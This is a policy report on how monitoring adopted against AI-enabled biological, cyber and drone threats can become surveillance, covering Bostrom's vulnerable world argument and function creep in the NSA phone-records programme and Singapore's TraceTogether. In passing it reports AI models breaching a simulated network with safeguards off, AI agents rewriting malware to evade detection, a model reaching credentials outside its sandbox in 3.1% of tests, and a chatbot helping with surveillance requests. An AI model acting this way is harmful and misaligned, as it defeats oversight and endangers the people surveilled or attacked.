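# Surveillance risks from monitoring and sensing adopted for AI-related security

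## What is monitored, and against which AI risks

Governments and companies are installing monitoring to guard against attacks that artificial intelligence makes easier, and much of it also records what ordinary people do. Health agencies test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, police forces and airports track drones, employers log activity on their networks, and AI companies scan what people type into chatbots. Advocates of these measures usually cite three dangers: biological weapons built with an AI model's help, cyberattacks that AI systems run largely on their own, and drones that choose their own targets. The surveillance risk is that records made to catch a few attackers end up with police, intelligence agencies, employers or advertisers, who use them for something else.

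Monitoring means collecting information about people, places or machines to detect a threat. It becomes surveillance when it lets a state or a company observe identifiable people and act on what it learns. Measuring virus fragments in a whole city's sewage, for example, would become surveillance if the sensor were on the drain of one house. Bulk collection means gathering data on everyone in a group, not only suspects. Metadata is information about a message or an action other than its content, such as who wrote to whom, when, and from which device. Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to purposes other than the one it was adopted for, often because a new use of existing equipment costs little.

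### How real the threats are

Cyberattacks are the AI risk with the strongest evidence. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 successes out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models were given the goal of controlling the research division's systems and devised their own techniques. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would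 succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In April, the best result on an easier, weakly defended network was Claude Mythos Preview's 3 complete runs in 10 attempts, according to AISI.

The set-up favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and a router error let the models start closer to the protected systems than intended. No security team was on duty, so the result does not show whether people watching the network would have caught the intrusion. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

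The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. It advised organisations to monitor continuously for signs of compromise, patch flaws within hours and take unnecessary systems off the internet. The last two measures don't require any new records of what people do.

Criminals and spies already work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. People still chose the targets, but when a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

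The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their usual safety classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous requests). Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it, so the models gave no significant help on the measure chosen in advance. But nine successes are too few to exclude a moderate effect. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and the researchers afterwards pooled the results to estimate a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from a modest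 loss to a 2.6-fold gain.

Those models are now well over a year old. In June 2026 Anthropic thought that its Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, but called this "much less clear" than for previous models. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon but, "with some uncertainty", could not replace the experts needed for a novel one. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of the novel-weapon threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a decisive jump in advance. An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the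 company's conclusion depends mostly on models failing to show expert judgement in exercises that people run and grade.

The trial and the company's judgements are compatible because they concern different generations of model, and because the trial tested hands-on laboratory work, where *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds that AI helps least. The review cites another study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on purely digital biology tasks as novices without it. AI seems to have made a biological attack easier to plan, but to have helped less with carrying it out. No published trial of this size has measured how much less for the models of late 2026.

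The danger comes from states as well as amateurs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's view that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. Checks on a chatbot's customers will do little to stop a state laboratory that runs its own model.

The best recent evidence of risk from autonomous drones is one case in Anthropic's misuse report. A small team in Russia, apparently freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate with no human decision. The team tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. So a small team can write such software, though Anthropic describes no attack that used it. The case is also weak evidence about the drones that a city's detectors are most likely to encounter. A person can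 fly a camera or a small explosive charge over a stadium by remote control, so much of the security argument for drone detection would hold without AI.

### Which measure answers which threat

| Measure | Threat | Who runs it | What it records | Identifiable people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater and air sampling with genetic sequencing | Biological | Health agencies, laboratories, airports | Genetic material from many people at once | Not normally; samples can contain human DNA |
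| Screening of DNA orders | Biological | Companies that make DNA | The sequence, the customer, the delivery address | Yes |
| Drone detectors | Drones | Police, airports, armed forces | Radio signals, flight paths, sometimes the pilot's position | Often the pilot |
| Cameras and microphones in public places | Drones and other physical attacks | Police, cities, private owners | Images, sound, time and place | Yes, including passers-by |
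| Network and staff monitoring | Cyber | Employers, security firms, state agencies | Logins, connections, files opened | Yes, through their accounts |
| Scanning of AI conversations | All three | AI companies | Requests, replies, account metadata | Usually |
| Identity checks for powerful models | Cyber and biological | AI companies | Name, employer, intended use | Yes |
| Tracking of AI chips and data centres | All three, through the training of dangerous models | Cloud companies, chip makers, governments | Location and use of chips, the customer | Mostly companies, some individuals |

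Several of these measures monitor a step that an attacker would find hard to avoid. DNA synthesis is the clearest example, because a design harms nobody until someone turns it into a molecule, and most people who want to do that have to order from a company. The worry is an old one. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how two Canadian scientists recreated the horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, using DNA fragments that came by mail. A check at such a step affects a fairly small group of customers, while cameras and conversation scanners affect everyone who walks past or logs in. That brings cameras and scanners closer to the universal monitoring that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued some technologies might justify.

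The entries in the table's last column depend on settings as much as on technology. Operators decide how many households share a sampling point, whether a camera system matches faces, and how long to keep company logs, and they can change these settings later without installing anything new.

### When a model's log is also its user's log

Some monitoring of AI systems records only what the system does and involves no monitoring of people. For example, before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

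Once a model has customers, a log of its actions also shows what those customers wanted, whether that was to find a clinic, rewrite a resignation letter or probe a server. To find out whether a suspicious action was dangerous, an investigator has to ask who requested it and why. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff detect concerning activity, review what the user was doing and then, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind it.

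In one case, a user in China was building software to pick targets among an opponent's air defences, with Taiwan as the default scenario. Account metadata and content flagged by the safeguards linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including a military academy. Few people would object to that result, but the Russian drone case is more awkward. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team and reported that eight of them held only ordinary freelance work, which it could know only by examining the activity in those accounts.

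Automated checks cover much more activity than investigations do, because a classifier has to assess harmless requests to find the harmful ones. Anthropic launched its public model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut those blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (alerts about people or events that pose no threat). A block is much less serious than a police report, and for most users it meant an answer from a weaker model. Those who need the less restricted version can apply through a verification programme, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for "vetted organizations". The company then holds a list of who works on sensitive biology and computer security, which helps with safety but would be equally useful to a spy.

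### How data passes between companies and the state

State and corporate surveillance differ mainly in what the watcher can do with the information. A state can arrest, prosecute or deport people, while a company can close an account, dismiss an employee or sell advertising. Companies often hold far more detailed records than any government agency does. Data passes between states and companies by three main routes.

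Before a court orders a company to hand over records, a judge at least looks at the police's reasons. An agency that buys data, or an analysis of it, usually avoids that review. Anthropic's misuse report describes a firm, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, that was using Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and attitude to the government, probably for government customers in the region. Anthropic banned the account while the firm's platform was still in a pilot stage.

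Finally, a company can voluntarily report a user to the authorities. Anthropic did this in 2026 after finding five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons work, including a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The company banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, but said it was not alleging any intent to harm, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Companies also warn one another, and a warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya.

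### The harms at stake

A thief or a careless employee can expose data even if whoever collected it never abuses their power, so each new archive built to defend against cyberattacks adds to what attackers can steal. AI-run intrusions have made such theft easier. The Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to open victims' live feeds.

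The people wrongly suspected are those whose lawful conduct resembles an attack. The chikungunya researchers only partly fit this description, because they had used an outside platform to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. But Anthropic says the same work can help produce a vaccine, and a scientist whose name reaches a security agency may never learn of it or get the chance to explain.

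Self-censorship is harder to count because it consists of things people don't do. A student doesn't ask a question about toxins, or an employee decides not to write to a journalist from a work laptop. Both can happen just because the person thinks they might be watched, even if no one is watching.

Surveillance also gives officials power over their opponents, and AI has made that power cheaper to use. Anthropic found that an Iranian unit had used Claude to go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to watch. A Chinese unit that gathered intelligence on religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant, a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic ties neither operation to equipment that a government had bought against AI threats. But the cost of paying people to read files used to limit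 what a state could do with the information such equipment collects, and AI is removing that limit.

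## The argument for monitoring everyone

Most monitoring today covers a place, a network or a group of customers. The best-known argument for monitoring everyone, all the time, is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to work out what would make such monitoring necessary, but doesn't say that the world should adopt it. His conditions are a useful test for the more modest systems that governments and companies are buying now.

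### From an invention to universal policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In Bostrom's version, a battery, a piece of metal and some glass are enough, so any inventive science student could destroy a city.

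The argument starts from a technology that gives individuals or small groups the power of mass destruction. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be for the argument to apply. A bomb that destroys one city is enough if almost anyone can build it, because hundreds of people eventually would. A pathogen that kills billions is enough even if five semi-skilled people need a year to make it. Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

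Bostrom argues that some people would use it to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and that punishment doesn't deter them. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

He then argues that gentler remedies fail. Stopping research everywhere is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy can at best delay the danger, because other scientists will rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works when they are scarce, but not when every household already has them.

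Bostrom also expects little from making people less inclined to destroy things. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or 10,000, and halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range, halving has about a 7.5% chance of helping. Bostrom himself guesses that it would cut the risk by 5 or 10%.

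That leaves what he calls "extremely effective preventive policing", the ability to stop any individual or small group from committing a serious crime, almost without fail. To do this, a state has to see the preparations as they happen. A single state that refused could leave every other state exposed, so for the worst technologies he adds a global authority strong enough to make all states comply.

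The third step has a gap. Bostrom shows that none of the gentler remedies is a general solution, but several partial remedies together might still cover the dangers that arise. His conclusion is strongest for a weapon that is easy to make from things people already own. Biological weapons aren't yet like that, since most would-be makers still have to order DNA and then succeed in the laboratory.

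### The freedom tag and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects suspicious activity, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in spaces that other sensors cover, which include most rooms and vehicles.

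The design has some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and other people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else such a system could be used.

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring fell in future to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2019, the year he published, at $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The total is 1.27% of the first figure and 0.80% of the second, so his claim held only at purchasing-power parity. The IMF projects output of $126.3 trillion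 and $222.8 trillion for 2026, which lowers the shares to 0.89% and 0.50%. Market rates are probably the fairer test for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. But Bostrom gives no breakdown of the $140, so the calculation shows only that a system at that price would be affordable.

He adds that the system would plausibly pay for itself even without preventing any catastrophe, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and save on police, courts and prisons. This is in tension with his claim that the danger of a black ball supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The savings come from using the tags against everyday crime, so the financial case for the system relies on function creep.

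Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn of possible inventions holds a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He argues that this possibility is a reason for stronger surveillance, in proportion to its likelihood, but he doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the others. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help majorities impose their views on everyone else. It could also make people bland and guarded, because they believe that everything they do is on the record. The summary of policy implications at the start of the paper can make him seem like an advocate, because it says that a general defence against such inventions "would need" real-time surveillance of the whole world, but it describes only what that defence requires, and he leaves open whether the world should adopt it.

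### How many alerts would be true

Bostrom doesn't calculate how often the system would be wrong. The answer depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, which is the share of people who really are plotting; the sensitivity *s*, the share of plotters that the system flags; and the false-positive rate *f*, the share of innocent people that it flags. The share of alerts that are true is then:

**true share = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)**

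If one person in a million is a plotter, a population of 8 billion contains 8,000 plotters. A system with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 7,920 of them, along with about 8 million innocent people. The system would judge about 99.9% of people correctly, but only about one alert in 1,000 would be true because innocent people so heavily outnumber plotters.

Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The system in the example would lock up about 1,010. He also mentions that a frightened state might detain anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack, but a person flagged by this system has only about a 0.1% chance. To reach a hundred to one, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%, and the state would still be holding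 some 800,000 innocent people.

In Bostrom's design, however, an alert goes to an officer for review before it can lead to an arrest. If this review is as accurate as the first check and its errors are independent, it clears all but about 8,000 of the innocent people and still flags 7,841 of the plotters, so roughly half of the remaining alerts are true. Monitoring fewer people has almost the same effect. If every plotter needs a material that only 8 million people handle, monitoring only those people raises the proportion of plotters from one per million to one per thousand, and about half the alerts are true after a single check.

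| Who is checked, and how | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one check | 7,920 | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everyone, one check with a tenth of the false positives | 7,920 | 800,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone, two independent checks | 7,841 | 8,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 million users of a necessary material, one check | 7,920 | 8,000 | 1 in 2 |

The second look would not require an especially large staff. If each of 8 million alerts took ten minutes, about 167,000 officers could clear them in one eight-hour shift. It is harder to make the second look independent of the first. An officer who watches the same video as the software will correct its obvious mistakes, but a chemist mixing something legal may look like a bomb-maker to both. Bostrom suggests in a note that 100 randomly chosen citizens could vote on an anonymised feed, but they would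 have the same problem. A check helps most when it brings in new information, for example through a call to the chemist's employer.

The figures also leave out time. If the software judged each person once a day at the same error rate, it would produce 8 million false alerts every day. If the errors were random, about 31% of innocent people would come under suspicion at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on people with unusual jobs or habits. The base rate might also be lower, because someone who would like to destroy a city isn't necessarily preparing to do it this year.

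A low share of true alerts is easier to accept when the consequences for the people flagged are milder. In other notes, Bostrom considers merely barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment, or requiring only people on a list of heightened concern to wear the tag. A one-in-1,000 chance that an alert is true may well justify asking someone about a purchase, but it is far from enough to justify prison.

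None of this helps with the plotters the system misses. At 99% sensitivity, the first check misses 80 of the 8,000, and the second wrongly clears another 79. If each of them could destroy a city, the system has failed at its main task. The more dangerous the technology, the less likely any realistic error rate is to be low enough. To bring the expected number of misses below one, the system would have to miss fewer than one plotter in 8,000. Long preparations would give it more chances to detect them, but otherwise the usual way to miss fewer plotters is to treat weaker signs as suspicious, which adds false alerts.

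### Objections and replies

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) begins by noting that few people want a catastrophe. She separates terrorists who want something, and with whom a government might negotiate, from people who want destruction for its own sake. The second group is much smaller and, she suspects, less competent. She also points out that terrible attacks already look feasible but don't happen, so either they are harder than they seem or existing defences work better than people think.

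Bostrom replies that a shortage of capable attackers doesn't help if the weapon is easy enough to make. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Each side is right about a different kind of technology. The shortage offers real protection when an attack needs a team, money and skill, but it would offer very little against a bomb made of glass and a battery.

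Brewer also doubts that surveillance is the best remedy, and would prefer several overlapping defences to a single system that everyone relies on. Controls on materials are an obvious candidate, including Bostrom's own suggestion that a few closely watched companies should make all synthetic DNA. He recommends starting with such partial measures, but warns that each covers only some of the dangers. As the table shows, they also produce about a thousandth as many false alerts as monitoring everyone. That seems a good reason to prefer them for the threats that exist in 2026.

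The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes acting even earlier, by mapping possible technologies and the links between them so that researchers can find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He answers the objection that the task is too complex by saying that people have wrongly declared many technologies impossible, and that sceptics have to prove this one is. That reply is weak, because the project depends on prediction and his evidence is a record of failed predictions. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives another example: Admiral William Leahy, an American expert on explosives, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. A good map would also help attackers, and Bostrom notes that work on assessing risks can itself spread dangerous knowledge.

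A more serious worry is that monitoring could itself cause a catastrophe, because whoever controls the tags can use them against opponents. Brewer fears a totalitarian government that nobody could ever remove, and adds that people who want to do harm would try to get jobs inside the system. Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which surveillance leads towards totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so enlarges the group that the surveillance was meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. If halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk only slightly, as Bostrom argues, doubling it should also raise the risk only slightly, though the danger of permanent tyranny doesn't depend on this effect.

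Bostrom's answer relies partly on technical safeguards. A system could require several independent bodies to agree before it operates, and could release only the information needed for a particular decision. Nielsen has a similar aim, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", where there are strong guarantees that a system suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are today, but he doesn't offer a worked-out design. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. That counts against the idea that mass data collection always ends in tyranny, although none of the three is trying to stop every crime before it happens.

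As part of his case against waiting for proof, Bostrom also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one that a government would rush to build in a crisis. A blogger might explain tomorrow how to turn last week's biology paper into a weapon, leaving days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and is risky even if nobody intends to activate it.

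Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but would reserve so extreme a remedy for a world in which a black ball is both very likely and imminent. The disagreement is hard to settle because the hypothesis covers every technology that anyone might ever invent, and no experiment can show that the urn is safe. If a lack of warning is itself a reason to build universal surveillance, then no evidence could count as a reason to wait, and the same reasoning would have applied in 1950 and will still apply in 2100.

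A standby system would be in use even before it was needed. Its owners would have to install the sensors, train the staff and test the software on real people, and they would soon find other uses for it. Bostrom expects much of the push towards total surveillance to come from such uses, and his examples range from targeted advertising to the suppression of political opposition.

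## How security monitoring spreads to other uses

A monitoring system's purpose can change without anyone proposing the change. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change that transforms what a system does with data without people noticing, and that is therefore open to dispute. The owners add one small use after another until the system does something its first supporters never agreed to. People who call this "creep" are objecting that small steps have added up to a change in kind, which should have been debated.

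In an essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, the author objects that definitions like this one make creep sound like an exception. The author thinks repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems because they are easy to alter and caught up in politics. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why some systems spread while others closed.

### Routes to a second use

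Investigators like records that already exist, because asking for a log takes far less work than sending officers to find witnesses. The request is also hard to refuse in any single case. In February 2021, Singapore's parliament debated whether police should have data from TraceTogether, an app that traced the contacts of Covid-19 patients. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, a speech he gave as minister of state for home affairs, Tan (2021) presented examples for each type of serious crime and asked members whether they would really deny police the information. Nearly every use passes this test, because helping a particular victim seems more important than everyone trusting the next health app a little less. Some members wanted to add lesser crimes to the list, but the government refused.

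The holder of the data may have no right to refuse to hand it over. Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the TraceTogether app, pointed out in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that this applies even to bank and telephone records protected by other laws. In other countries a court may have to issue the order. Lawmakers tend to write such powers in general terms, so the powers cover databases that nobody had imagined when the law was written. A company or ministry therefore can't guarantee that its records will be used only as it promised, because police or a court may order it to hand them over.

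Joining two datasets can reveal what neither shows alone. Singapore's TraceTogether app logged which phones had been near each other, but not where. A second system, SafeEntry, made people check in at shops and other venues. *Whoops, turns out TraceTogether data isn't only used for contact tracing* (2021), from the Singaporean newsletter We, The Citizens, explains that when the government began to merge the two, it became possible to track people's whereabouts along with their contacts. Suppose Mei's phone logged Arun's at three o'clock, and Arun had checked in at a shopping mall ten minutes earlier. Mei was probably at the mall too. TraceTogether also at first asked only for a phone number but later required a national identity number, which makes it much easier to match a person with other government files.

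Financial incentives also spread monitoring to other uses, but more slowly. A city might pay $10 million for drone detectors that last ten years and cost $1 million a year to run. A new use worth $1.2 million a year would not justify buying the system, which costs $2 million a year once the purchase price is included. But after the detectors are installed, that use is worth more than the running cost, so it justifies keeping them even if no drones appear. The vendor has a reason to suggest such uses, and the department that runs the system has jobs and a budget to protect.

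People also get used to being monitored, although the evidence is mixed. By June 2020, 1.5 million people had downloaded TraceTogether voluntarily. By January 2021, 78% of residents had the app or a small wearable token that did the same job, mostly because the government had signalled that they would soon need one to enter places like shopping malls. Some chose the token because they didn't trust the app. This uptake looks more like resignation than habit, but either would make the next system easier to introduce.

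Emergency powers can also last because officials keep renewing them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Until early 2006, its authority came from presidential orders that lasted 30 to 45 days each, according to *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), congressional testimony by the chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. That implies about 35 to 55 consecutive orders. Officials risk little by renewing such a power for another month, but they take the blame if they refuse and an attack follows.

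### When software does the reading

A shortage of analysts used to limit all of these routes. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that AI is removing that limit. Computers have long collected people's locations, contacts and purchases. AI can also analyze the content of their messages and answer complicated questions about what they did. By comparison, the FBI's hunt for communists in the 1950s and 1960s relied on wiretaps, opened letters, informants and paper index cards.

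A city with 1,000 cameras that keeps footage for 30 days holds 720,000 hours of video at any time. One person watching for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 409 years to see it all. Police looked only at the few hours around a known crime, and this probably protected passers-by better than any written rule. Software that can search the whole archive for a face or a red coat removes that protection without new cameras, and possibly without any change to the city's policy on what it records or how long it keeps it.

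Language models make less difference for data that computers could already process. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) describes an earlier NSA programme, SKYNET, which used communications metadata from 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. Call records are rows of numbers, which computers have sorted for decades. Language models matter more for the speech, pictures and ordinary writing that microphones, cameras and chatbot logs record.

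AI also makes the tools cheaper to build. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug software for spotting human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. When Hussain tested ChatGPT in spring 2026, it gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. She chose the requests to see what kinds of help it would give, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it helps in general. Still, an agency that once needed a specialist contractor to search its old files may now need only a chatbot and one capable programmer.

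Cheap analysis can be inaccurate, and people still have to check the false alerts. The essay on Schneier's blog predicts instant fines for littering and jaywalking without enough evidence. Its main example, a Chinese debtor whose face and identity number appeared on a billboard in Beijing, shows that such a system can exist, but not that other countries will build one.

### The American telephone records

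The NSA's programme recorded which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed a related programme that intercepted the content of international calls and emails. The telephone companies then became nervous about handing over records without a court order, so the government looked for a law that would let a court compel them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the government stretched the meaning of Section 215 to cover the programme.

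The original law, from 1998, let the FBI ask a secret court for records from four kinds of business, such as car rental firms. The FBI had to show specific facts suggesting that the person was a foreign power's agent. In 2001 Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended the law to "any tangible things" and removed the need for suspicion of a particular person. In 2006 Congress added a requirement that the records be "relevant" to an investigation. The government then argued that practically everyone's call records were relevant, because its method of finding terrorists worked only on a bulk collection. The Board later called this reading circular. A judge accepted the government's application in May 2006 without writing an opinion, and no judge on that court wrote one for this programme until August 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked its existence.

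Congress had been debating the limits of Section 215 in public while government lawyers were secretly planning to use it this way. In the application, the lawyers also relied on a 2004 decision that allowed bulk collection of internet metadata. That decision covered only channels likely to carry terrorist messages, and analysts could go no more than two steps from a suspect. The telephone application covered calls in general and would have let analysts go three steps. If every number is in contact with 100 others and none overlap, two steps from one suspect reach 10,100 numbers and three steps reach 1,010,100.

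Before a search, one of 22 NSA officials had to find reasonable suspicion that the starting number was associated with terrorism. In 2012 the court let the NSA automate the searches. Software gathered the records within three steps of every approved number into a "corporate store", which analysts could search without any new finding of suspicion.

The programme produced modest results. After the leaks, the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which this programme or another had contributed to a success, 12 of which involved Section 215. The Board examined all 12 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In five cases, the records had helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, which can save investigators time. In one case, they had arguably identified an unknown suspect,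 who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but wasn't planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

In the case of Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, which officials often cited, the bulk records supplied a telephone number for one accomplice, whom the FBI already knew about. The NSA had discovered Zazi through emails to an Al-Qaeda courier it was already monitoring, and he abandoned the plan when he learned that the authorities were watching him.

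Two of the Board's five members disagreed with its call to end the programme, and all five accepted that intelligence can be valuable even if it never stops an attack by itself. The Board found no deliberate abuse. The NSA had broken the court's rules mostly through mistakes in a very large and complicated system, and Medine described "mission creep" as a danger rather than something the Board had found. The law was being used for something far from its original purpose, but no one has shown that the data was used outside counterterrorism.

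Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, passed after a one-day lapse in the old powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. The companies now kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a specific target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the NSA still received more than 434 million records in 2018, including duplicates, covering over 19 million telephone numbers. FCW, a publication on government technology, put the number of targets that year at 11, or about 1.7 million numbers per target. One critic told FCW that errors could spread too, because a single bad record at the first step from a target could bring in a huge number at the second.

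The NSA couldn't stop the errors from recurring, so it suspended the programme and decommissioned the collection equipment, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*, by the next chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Members of the Board said the reformed version had cost more than $100 million over three years. That spending didn't keep the programme running, but the Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the legal power permanently.

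That power expired on March 15, 2020. The House had voted to extend it for three years, but the two chambers couldn't agree on wider reforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Under an exception, investigations begun before that date could still use it. The Department of Justice later confirmed that the FBI had not used the lapsed powers for new foreign intelligence investigations, but said the government had relied on the exception in a limited number of older ones.

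### Singapore's broken promise

With TraceTogether, a second user gained access to the data itself. The app kept an encrypted log of nearby phones on the owner's handset for 25 days, and the health ministry received it only if the owner tested positive. Balakrishnan (2020), in *TraceTogether Programme*, told parliament that the data was "only used for contact tracing". At a press conference the same month, he said it was "purely for contact-tracing. Period." CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* reports that in a November 2020 survey, 68% of Singaporeans had high or very high confidence that the government would keep to this.

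On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021) replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) applied to it as to any other data. The next day, Balakrishnan said he "had not thought of the CPC" when he made his promise. He had since considered asking for an exemption but decided against it.

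Police had already requested the data once, after a murder in May 2020, but got nothing useful because the suspect didn't have the app on his phone. The newsletter We, The Citizens asked why nobody elsewhere in government had corrected the minister in the six months after his promise. It added that if anyone had corrected him privately, the public should have heard about it.

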